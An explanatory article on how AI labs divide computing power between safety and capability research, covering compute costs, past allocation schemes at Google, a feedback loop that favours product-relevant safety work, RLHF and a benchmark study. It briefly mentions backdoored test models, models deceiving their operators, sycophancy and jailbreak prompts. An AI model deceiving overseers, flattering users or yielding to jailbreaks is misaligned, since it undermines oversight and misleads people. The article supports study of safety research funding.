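# How AI labs divide computing power between safety and capability research

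## What a compute budget is and why labs have to ration it

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They own or rent very large numbers of chips but never have enough for every project their researchers propose. A compute budget is the amount of compute a team or project may use over a set period. OpenAI, for instance, reassessed its budgets every quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

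How labs divide compute matters for AI safety because safety researchers use the same chips as colleagues who make models more capable. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a single safety problem, and Anthropic has since published the fraction of its research compute that goes to safety work.

### Units of compute

The simplest unit of compute is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Compute can also be measured, more roughly, in gigawatts of data center capacity. Epoch AI derived its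 estimates from the capacity OpenAI disclosed that it rented, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Money is the third. The cost of a training run is the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly rental price per chip. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, running 70,000 chips for 120 days would take about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $400 million at $2 per chip-hour.

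Where the number of chips is unknown, the calculation can start from the arithmetic that the training required, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, abbreviated FLOP). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training. An H100 peaks at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so at 25 percent utilization, a model that took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would need about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million at $2 an hour. Experiments tend to have lower utilization than big training runs because chips sit idle while researchers debug a program or restart a failed job. A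 dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so a lab's split between the two in dollars can differ from its split in operations.

### What the chips are for

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces a model the lab releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. R&D compute covers all of this work, including the final run, but not serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The OpenAI figure is based on documents shown to investors, which include some projections, while the R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from their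 stock-market filings. If the OpenAI estimate is roughly right, about nine tenths of the company's R&D compute spending went to work other than final runs, and managers have the most choice over how to divide that part.

Inference means running a trained model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with about $5 billion on R&D compute. Labs also use inference internally. Staff use models to write code and analyze results, and researchers run models repeatedly in experiments. This internal use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and test software on their own), valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month.

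The share of compute that goes to customers varies by lab and by year. The economist Li Gan calculated from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026 (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). The remainder includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, as well as R&D.

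The main distinction within research is purpose. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more, whether by training stronger ones or by testing better methods. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm, and one branch of it, alignment research, is meant to make models pursue what people intend. For example, a safety team might deliberately train a model with a hidden flaw and then check whether the team's detection methods find it. Mixed-purpose work makes models both safer and more capable or useful. A plausible example is a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully, since customers also want that.

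These labels describe researchers' goals, and the chips do much the same arithmetic whatever the goal. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training or inference, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Any figure for a lab's safety share, the fraction of its compute used for safety research, depends on how someone classified work that serves both purposes.

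A lab's safety share also depends on which total it is measured against. Gan's model starts from a hypothetical lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. That 5 percent of total compute is about 9 percent of R&D compute (5 parts in 55), which excludes the compute for customers.

### Why more chips have not ended the shortage

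Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the labs' spending on it, though the comparison is inexact because spending and computing power are different units. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic and OpenAI could outgrow the market because they started with a modest share of it. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies hold most of the chips, so a lab that wants more has to outbid other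 buyers. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

A lab cannot quickly buy enough compute to end a shortage. Anthropic contracts for most of its compute years ahead, and what it buys at short notice "currently costs significantly more", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company blamed this short-term compute for most of its $567 million operating loss that quarter. By then it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. In any one quarter, though, a lab's stock of chips is close to fixed, so managers have to divide what is available.

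Demand for compute shows no sign of levelling off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that better chips and software make each task cheaper, but usage grows faster than costs fall, so total spending keeps climbing, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an audience in June 2026 that he expects the world never to have enough compute to meet demand (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). He has an interest in the claim, since OpenAI presents its large compute holdings to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. But Anthropic also states in its own filing, quoted by Gan, that demand has historically exceeded its capacity.

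Even Nvidia, which makes the chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), rations them internally. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that when he asks for more, chief executive Jensen Huang answers, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Nvidia gives up a sale when it gives a chip to its researchers, and an AI lab that does the same has one less chip to serve paying customers.

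### Compute compared with salaries and headcount

These companies also spend more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion on staff and everything else combined. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic numbers somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Company filings from MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer evidence. MiniMax spent roughly three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent roughly two and a half times as much.

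Managers can steer research so directly through compute partly because it is expensive, and partly because researchers' effort can't replace it. Researchers may have some freedom over what to study, and they can work extra hours on a neglected idea or persuade a colleague to help. But an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week can't run without them, however many people are willing to work on it. A lab could double a team's headcount without enabling it to run any more large experiments.

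Teams can partly work around a shortage of compute. Catanzaro told Goldman that the shortage at Nvidia pushed his group to make its Nemotron models more efficient, and a team with few chips can choose smaller models or questions that take less compute to answer. Some safety work needs hardly any compute, such as theoretical analysis or the study of how models already in use behave. Gan's model includes the assumption that half of what a lab learns about safety at its starting allocation would come without dedicated compute. A compute budget seems to constrain a team in proportion to how much its questions depend on large experiments.

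The distinction between chips and staff is weakening. When a researcher hands a week of programming to a coding agent, the agent's work uses some of the lab's computing power. In 2026, Anthropic's research arm described a scenario in which AI systems fully improve themselves and available compute determines the pace of progress almost entirely, Tom's Hardware reported. Labs have not reached that point, but as agents do more of the research, a team's compute budget increasingly determines how much labor it has as well as how many experiments it can run.

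### What 100 chips cost

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 chips to divide between two projects over a 90-day quarter. The capability project trains trial models, each using 100 chips for 30 days. The safety project tests models for dangerous behavior, with each test using 10 chips for 10 days. The lab initially gives 900 chips to the capability project and 100 to the safety project.

| Chips for capability / safety | Trial models per quarter | Safety tests per quarter |
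|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 (starting point) | 27 | 90 |
| 800 / 200 | 24 | 180 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 30 | 0 |

The 100 chips provide 216,000 chip-hours, worth $432,000 at $2 an hour, whichever project uses them. But the opportunity cost, which is what the lab gives up by choosing one project over the other, differs greatly. The lab loses three of its 27 trial models if the chips go to the safety project, and all of its safety tests if they go to the capability project.

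Counting runs is a crude measure of progress, because researchers usually learn less from the tenth experiment on a question than from the first. In Gan's model, capability progress therefore rises with the square root of compute, and so does the half of safety learning that needs compute. In this example, moving 100 chips to safety slows capability progress by about 6 percent and speeds up safety learning by about 21 percent. Moving 100 chips the other way speeds up capability progress by about 5 percent and cuts safety learning in half. These percentages depend on the assumed curves, but under any curves, a transfer that barely changes the large project's budget can double the small project's budget or eliminate it.

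A real lab also uses chips to serve customers, so the safety project could get its 100 chips from those without taking any from the capability project. Customers would then get slower service or lose it.

### How far compute resembles a currency

Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) calls compute capacity "the currency of the AI race" between companies. Compute also works like a currency inside a lab, because it is scarce, managers can grant it in small or large amounts, and it is, at least broadly, exchangeable between projects. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, describes the compute it supplies to its researchers, customers and own staff as "a single, fungible pool". According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), the company spent years building software that assigns jobs to the different makes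 of chip it rents from several suppliers.

A team that wants computing power has to make a case for it, as it would for a grant. Catanzaro said that Nemotron won more support once people inside Nvidia understood how much it mattered to the company, and he presents it as important to Nvidia's future, not as "a science project".

A compute budget differs from a financial budget in several ways. The most obvious is that unused compute can't be saved, so leaving a chip idle tonight doesn't add to the compute available tomorrow. A manager can promise a team extra compute next quarter if it uses less now, but that compute will have to come from next quarter's chips, which other teams will also want.

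A fixed grant of chips also shrinks quickly as a share of a fast-growing lab's total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If a team has 100 of a lab's 1,000 chips and the lab grows to 4,000 a year later, the team can still run the same experiments, but its share falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. It therefore makes a large difference within a year or two whether a lab promises a number of chips or a percentage.

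Compute is also harder to divide than money. Large training runs need many chips at the same time, with fast connections between them, so a thousand scattered chip-hours may be useless to a team that needs a thousand chips for one hour.

Finally, a team often cannot trade its compute allocation. It usually has permission to use chips for an approved purpose, and any chips it does not need go back to the common pool without the team getting anything in return. The lab may also be unable to reassign some of its own capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may lack operational control over the chips that serve those customers. Without that control, the lab cannot move the chips to any research.

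## Credits, auctions and committees: rationing computer time before 2023

Long before AI labs existed, organizations tried several ways of sharing scarce computers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes the two traditional ones. The operator either gives every user an equal share, or gives the users it considers more important larger quotas or the right to interrupt other people's jobs. A third way is to let users bid against each other.

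Equal shares and priority rankings both run into trouble because the operator doesn't know how much each job is worth. Equal shares don't take a job's value into account. With priorities, *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users have every reason to claim the highest one, and that an administrator who sets priorities for them will be slow and make mistakes. Bidding discourages exaggerated claims of urgency, because a team that spends its budget on one job can't spend it on another.

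The idea of a market in computer time goes back at least to 1968, when Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* applied to computers an arrangement in which people buy something now to use later. In *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, a memo about a shared computer at Stanford University, Levinthal (1974) suggested sorting users into perhaps three classes as a simpler alternative to a "currency". The top class would hold only the main projects of users who were central to SUMEX's goals, so whoever defined those goals would also decide who got the computer. That class would start small enough that its projects alone could not overload the machine.

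### Google's auction for cluster capacity

Google tested bidding on a large scale in the late 2000s. The trial covered ordinary processors, memory and disk space in its clusters (large groups of connected machines), not AI chips. The bidders were engineering teams, and they were buying quotas for long-term use, not a place in tonight's queue. The auction worked as follows:

1. Google gave each team a budget in an internal currency called budget dollars.
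2. Google set a reserve price, the lowest price it would accept, for each resource in each cluster. This was the cost of the resource multiplied by a weight that depended on how busy the cluster was. The weight was above 1 for overused resources and at most 1 for underused ones, and it climbed steeply as a cluster filled up.
3. Each team entered the bundle of resources it wanted and the most it would pay for the whole bundle. Processors are of little use without memory and disk in the same place, so a single bid covered all of them. A team could also list alternatives, such as the same bundle in a different cluster. Teams with spare capacity could offer it for sale at a minimum price.
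4. A program then ran a "clock auction". Starting from the reserve prices, it picked the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team and dropped any team whose bundle cost more than its limit. It added up the remaining demand, raised the price of every resource that was still oversubscribed, and repeated the process until there was no shortage.
5. Each winner received its whole bundle and paid the final prices, which were the same per unit for everyone. Losers received nothing and paid nothing.

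In each round of step 4, the program raised the price of an oversubscribed resource by this rule:

new price = old price + the smaller of (α × excess demand) and δ

Here α is a small constant that controls how strongly prices respond to a shortage, and δ caps how much a price can rise in one round. Stokely and colleagues added the cap because prices otherwise moved too fast in the early rounds and too slowly in the later ones.

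Suppose three teams are bidding for 100 units of processing capacity on a cluster. Team A wants 60 units and will pay up to $180, team B wants 50 and will pay up to $100, and team C wants 40 and will pay up to $100. At an opening price of $1 a unit, total demand is 150 units, so the price rises by 10 cents a round. All three teams are still bidding at $2.00. At $2.10, team B's 50 units would cost $105, so it drops out. Demand is now exactly 100 units and the auction ends. Team A pays $126 and team C pays $84, both well below their limits. Team B gets nothing, although it was willing to pay $2.00 a unit, 10 cents less than the final price.

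Google's program repeated this calculation during the bidding period and displayed provisional prices, so teams could revise their bids before the final, binding run. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, a run took a few minutes. A theoretical weakness of the method is that it finds prices that remove every shortage but doesn't search for the most valuable of the many allocations that would do so.

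### What happened in the trial

Google had run six auctions over several months when Stokely and colleagues wrote up the results. Prices rose for resources that had been oversubscribed under the old fixed prices. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters and most offers to sell came from overused ones, as the reserve prices were designed to encourage. Some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, apparently because reconfiguring their software would have cost them more. A central planner would have struggled to predict which teams would move and which would stay.

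Teams also got better at bidding. Across the three auctions for which the paper gives figures, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9 percent to 0.09 percent. The share of trades that went through rose from 59 percent to 88 percent, then fell to 50 percent. Some teams learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next, and Google responded by designing a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

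Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in utilization, but they describe no comparison group, and most of them worked for Google. The trial is decent evidence that teams respond to internal prices. It is much weaker evidence on whether an auction picks the right projects, because the paper doesn't explain how Google set each team's initial budget, and a team with twice the budget can outbid a team with a better idea. The auction moved work to where there was room for it, but Google had largely decided whose work mattered most when it set the budgets.

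*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (AuYoung, Chun and colleagues, 2007) describes two working auction systems, one for PlanetLab (a network of computers that researchers shared) and one for a large set of networked sensors. Some users would not or could not accept the risk of losing an auction, so the researchers added a "buy-it-now" option that let them get machines immediately at a higher price. The researchers also proposed a tax on savings, since users who pile up currency can distort later auctions.

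### Equal credits at Google Brain

Google Brain, an AI research group that later became part of Google DeepMind, used a scheme much closer to equal shares. David Luan, who had led engineering at OpenAI before becoming one of Brain's leaders, described it in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Under what he called the Brain Credit Marketplace, each researcher had a credit they could exchange for chips, and the number of chips depended on supply and demand. To run a giant job, Luan said, you "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

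Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who co-invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), confirmed the outline of the system in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared it to a universal basic income and said that "basically everyone had one credit and you could pool them".

Neither man gave the exact pricing rule, but a simple version shows why large jobs were hard to organize. If every credit in use buys an equal slice of the chips, then

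chips for a project = total chips × (credits the project holds ÷ credits in use)

With 1,000 chips and 100 researchers all using their credits, each credit provides 10 chips. A training run that needs 200 chips takes 20 credits, so the organizer has to persuade 19 colleagues to contribute theirs and give up their own experiments while the run lasts. If some researchers are away or have nothing to run, each remaining credit provides more chips, but a project can't rely on those extra chips for a long run.

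Luan blamed this system for Google's failure to beat OpenAI to a model like GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Google had the chips and had invented the transformer, and in 2017 Shazeer was already talking about models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, and that it would then have "destroyed" OpenAI.

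Luan described OpenAI's approach as close to the opposite. Its leaders left some room for researchers' own ideas but organized most of the work around a few large scientific goals. He saw his job there as that of a "portfolio allocator", who persuades talented people to work on a small number of good ideas, moves resources toward whatever starts working and disbands what doesn't.

Luan's explanation of Google's delay has some weaknesses. He worked at Brain after leaving OpenAI, so he saw the credit system from inside only after the period when he worried about Google beating GPT-3. He also attributed OpenAI's win to the management style he had promoted there.

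Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Latent Space in 2026 that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's diagnosis. But the fragmentation he described went beyond the credit system. Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind, then a separate organization, each had their own large-model projects, which divided Google's best people as well as its chips. Pooling credits within Brain would not have brought in DeepMind's resources. Dean wrote a one-page memo calling the arrangement stupid and proposing a single combined effort, which became Gemini, Google's main family of models.

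Dean also told Patel that one reason Google was slow with chatbots was that people there judged the models by the standards of a search engine, found them too often wrong, and didn't realize how useful they would be for tasks such as drafting a letter. That could explain why Google released a chatbot late, but not why it failed to train a larger model early. So equal credits probably made it harder to start a GPT-3-sized training run at Brain, though Luan's stronger claim that a different rule would have let Google win is a guess.

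Shazeer, who by Luan's account had wanted to train such a model, viewed the credit system more favorably than Luan did. He thought it encouraged people to drop a failing project, since they kept their credit and could spend it on something else. Google has allocated chips for Gemini mostly from the top down, and Shazeer said this led to more collaboration and fewer cases of five groups building the same thing. The drawback is that a team's chips now depend on how well its work seems to be going. A leader may hear from hundreds of groups that their projects are going great and need more chips, and a group has less reason to admit that its idea has failed. Shazeer wanted a mixture of the two systems.

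### How a safety project would fare under each rule

Luan, Shazeer and Dean were talking about how to build stronger models, and Google's auction served ordinary engineering teams, so any account of how a safety project would have done under these rules is an inference. The table covers a hypothetical project that would make models safer but add nothing to a product.

| Rule | Projects it favors | Likely result for the safety project |
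|---|---|---|
| Equal credits | Many small ones | A modest, dependable supply of chips, but rarely enough for a large experiment |
| Bidding | Those with rich sponsors | Depends on the budget it starts with; little if budgets follow revenue |
| Decision by leadership | The leaders' own priorities | Anything from nothing to a very large grant, which leaders can later withdraw |

Equal credits best protect the project from indifference. If 5 of the 100 researchers in the earlier example work on safety, they control 50 of the 1,000 chips and don't have to convince anyone that their work will pay off. The safety share of research compute equals the safety researchers' share of the staff, so managers can still shrink it by hiring fewer of them. Large experiments are harder to arrange. A 200-chip safety experiment on a large model requires 15 credits from people outside the team, who would be postponing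 their own work for a result that may not help it. A capability researcher organizing a big training run also needs other people's credits, but can at least offer contributors a share in a stronger model.

Bidding looks bad for safety at first. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual goal of such systems as giving resources to the users who get the most value from them. But a bid can only reflect value to someone who has a budget, and much of the benefit of preventing an AI accident would go to people outside the company, who have none. If managers set budgets according to expected revenue, a safety team could end up like team B in the example above, with no chips.

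The case for bidding is stronger if the lab's leaders give the safety team a generous initial budget. The team could then spend it without defending each experiment. If it held a fixed 5 percent of all the currency, price rises that affected everyone equally would not reduce its share of the chips. It might even get more than 5 percent, because Google's trial rewarded teams that could move to unpopular clusters, and a safety experiment with no customers waiting for it can often run wherever prices are low. This advantage would disappear for safety tests that must finish before a model's release, when other teams may be bidding the most.

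Leadership decisions have the widest range of outcomes. A chief executive who cares about safety can quickly give one project thousands of chips, without credits or an auction, and take them back a month later. The incentive that Shazeer noticed may also affect safety teams more than others. A capability team reports success by showing a better model, whereas a safety team's most important finding may be that a model is dangerous or that a promising safeguard doesn't work. If leaders give chips to whatever seems to be going well, a safety team with such a finding has to persuade them that it was worth the computing time.

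## Why safety results that improve models win more compute

A safety team can argue for computing time more easily when its results also improve the model. If a method makes a chatbot less likely to invent facts, customers benefit, and a manager can justify the computing time as a product improvement. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its operators could matter more in the long run, but its computing time is harder to justify. When leaders give chips to whatever has recently produced benefits, the gap in computing time between two such projects can widen with every budget.

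### The feedback loop

The process has five steps:

1. A team gets a result that raises a score the lab tracks or helps to sell a product.
2. The lab's leaders see a return on the compute the team used.
3. They give the team a larger budget in the next round.
4. The team runs more and larger experiments, which produce more results.
5. Other researchers notice which work gets chips, and they join it or redesign their own projects to resemble it.

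The loop can operate even if leaders care about safety, as long as they see product gains sooner and more clearly than safety gains. They probably do, because a lab can find out within weeks whether customers prefer a new model but may never find out whether a safeguard prevented an accident. Step 5 also makes the loop hard for leaders to notice. If researchers stop proposing work that they expect leaders to reject, the leaders may conclude that nobody wants to do it.

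The following illustration uses invented numbers. A lab has three kinds of research, and each quarter it multiplies each one's share of compute by the return that leaders saw from it, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 percent:

new share = (old share × return) ÷ (sum of old share × return over all three)

Capability research starts with 80 percent of the compute and has a return of 1.5. Mixed-purpose safety work starts with 10 percent and has the same return. Safety work with no product value also starts with 10 percent, but its return is 1.0. In the first quarter, multiplying each share by its return gives 120, 15 and 10, which add up to 145, so the share for safety work with no product value falls to 10 ÷ 145, or 6.9 percent.

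| After quarter | Capability research | Mixed-purpose safety | Safety with no product value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

Within a year, the safety work with no product value loses almost four fifths of its share, although nobody decided to shut it down and it is as productive as before. Mixed-purpose safety work barely increases its share, because capability research earns the same return and starts eight times as large. Safety research as a whole falls from 20 percent of the lab's research compute to 13 percent, and most of what remains is mixed-purpose.

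Growth in the lab's total computing power hides some of this. If the lab expands from 1,000 chips to 4,000 over the same year, the project with no product value goes from 100 chips to 86, which its researchers might see as a flat budget. Mixed-purpose safety work goes from 100 chips to 435.

The result depends heavily on the gap in returns. With returns of 1.1 and 1.0 instead of 1.5 and 1.0, the last project would still have 7.1 percent after four quarters. The illustration also ignores diminishing returns. A manager who considered what the next 100 chips would achieve, instead of what the average chip had achieved so far, might well give them to the smallest project.

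### How an alignment method became a product

The best-known safety method that also improved a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers first tried it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's alignment team later applied it to GPT-3, which the company had trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. Predicting text is different from doing what a user asks, and GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions.

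Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained the new models, called InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a person would like an answer and expresses this as a score.
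3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it toward answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started.

The reward model turns preferences into numbers through this relation:

odds that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B = e<sup>(score of A − score of B)</sup>

If one answer scores one point higher than another, a contractor has about a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring one.

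Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task.

The safety gains were less consistent. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no less without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It was also no less biased, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. They had put helpfulness first during training, so the method most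 improved what customers would notice.

Training InstructGPT with feedback also took little compute. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT model with feedback took 60, or 1.6 percent as much, and training a model only to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9. On H100 chips running at 25 percent of peak speed and rented at $2 an hour, the feedback training would need about 5,800 chip-hours, worth about $12,000, and GPT-3 would need about 350,000, worth about $700,000. OpenAI paid different prices because it used older chips, and these estimates leave out the contractors' wages and the experiments along the way. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers had.

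An alignment tax is the performance lost, or the extra cost to the developer, in making a model safer. The first version of InstructGPT had one, doing worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests. Its researchers removed most of the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the final stage of training. They warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its paid API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, after training it with "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection.

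Another method with a similar appeal is process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning instead of only for a correct final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) presents the method as safer because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and have approved. The paper also reports that it improved performance in mathematics, which it calls a negative alignment tax, and suggests that this could lead more developers to adopt the method. It leaves open whether the gain extends beyond mathematics.

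### How much evidence there is for the loop

InstructGPT is good evidence for the beginning of the loop. An alignment team at OpenAI produced a measurable improvement, argued that it was worth more than a larger model, and saw the company put it into a product. There is almost no direct public evidence for the next step, in which a team gets more compute because of a particular safety result. The InstructGPT paper reports the compute used for training runs, and OpenAI's announcement compares the feedback stage with GPT-3's original training, but neither shows how many chips the alignment team had before its success or how many it received afterward. A team whose best result needed only 1.6 percent of the compute of the original training run might even have gained influence without needing much more compute.

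People also disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a researcher who had worked on RLHF argued in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference from GPT-3", and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment. The commenter oversimplified, because OpenAI also built ChatGPT on a newer model than GPT-3 and offered it to the public free in a convenient chat window. Still, contractors in the InstructGPT study preferred the feedback-trained model about 73 percent of the time over one trained only to imitate good answers. So feedback made a difference that people noticed, although a preference in a test doesn't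 translate directly into sales.

There is better evidence that leaders move compute toward work they expect to succeed, but it concerns capability research. According to Shazeer, the chips a team gets at Google depend on how well its work seems to be going. According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, OpenAI gave up video generation to concentrate on its main language models, which Brockman considered the right technology to bet on.

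In the other example, OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of compute in 2026 on a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company started the effort after hearing rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. OpenAI did not plan to claim the prize, and presented the solution as evidence of how fast its systems were improving. Leaders can evidently find a lot of compute quickly for a result that will attract wide attention. But rivalry with Anthropic explains this decision at least as well as any past return does.

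In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its secured compute to research on a future problem with little immediate product value. The pledge counts against a simple version of the loop, because it shows that leaders can choose to reward something other than recent returns. The loop is therefore best treated as a plausible tendency, which fits what is known about how labs reward capability research. Nobody outside the labs can say how strongly it affects safety teams.

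### When a safety score measures capability

The loop starts with a measured result, so it matters what the measurements capture. If a safety score goes up whenever a model gets more capable, capability researchers can raise it just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common such scores are. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

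They first gave 26 chat models an overall capability score. To do this they collected each model's results on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the results on a common scale, and used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single combination of the 12 that varied most from model to model. That one number captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

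correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n<sup>2</sup> − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. Their ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 80 percent.

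For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. Some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, were:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
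| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives helpful answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
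| WMDP, biosecurity section | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. Many also correlated with training compute, at 91.6 percent for QuALITY. A lab could therefore report better results on several well-known safety tests after a large training run, even if its safety team had contributed nothing.

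Sometimes the result depended on how researchers scored the same property. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds a term for miscalibration to one that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model tends to get a better score even if it is no better at judging its own uncertainty.

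Ren and colleagues write that popular benchmarks influence where funding and other resources go, but they did not measure any lab's budget. They also left out safety fields without established benchmarks, including research on how models work internally. A team in such a field may be at a disadvantage in winning compute because it has no familiar score to show.

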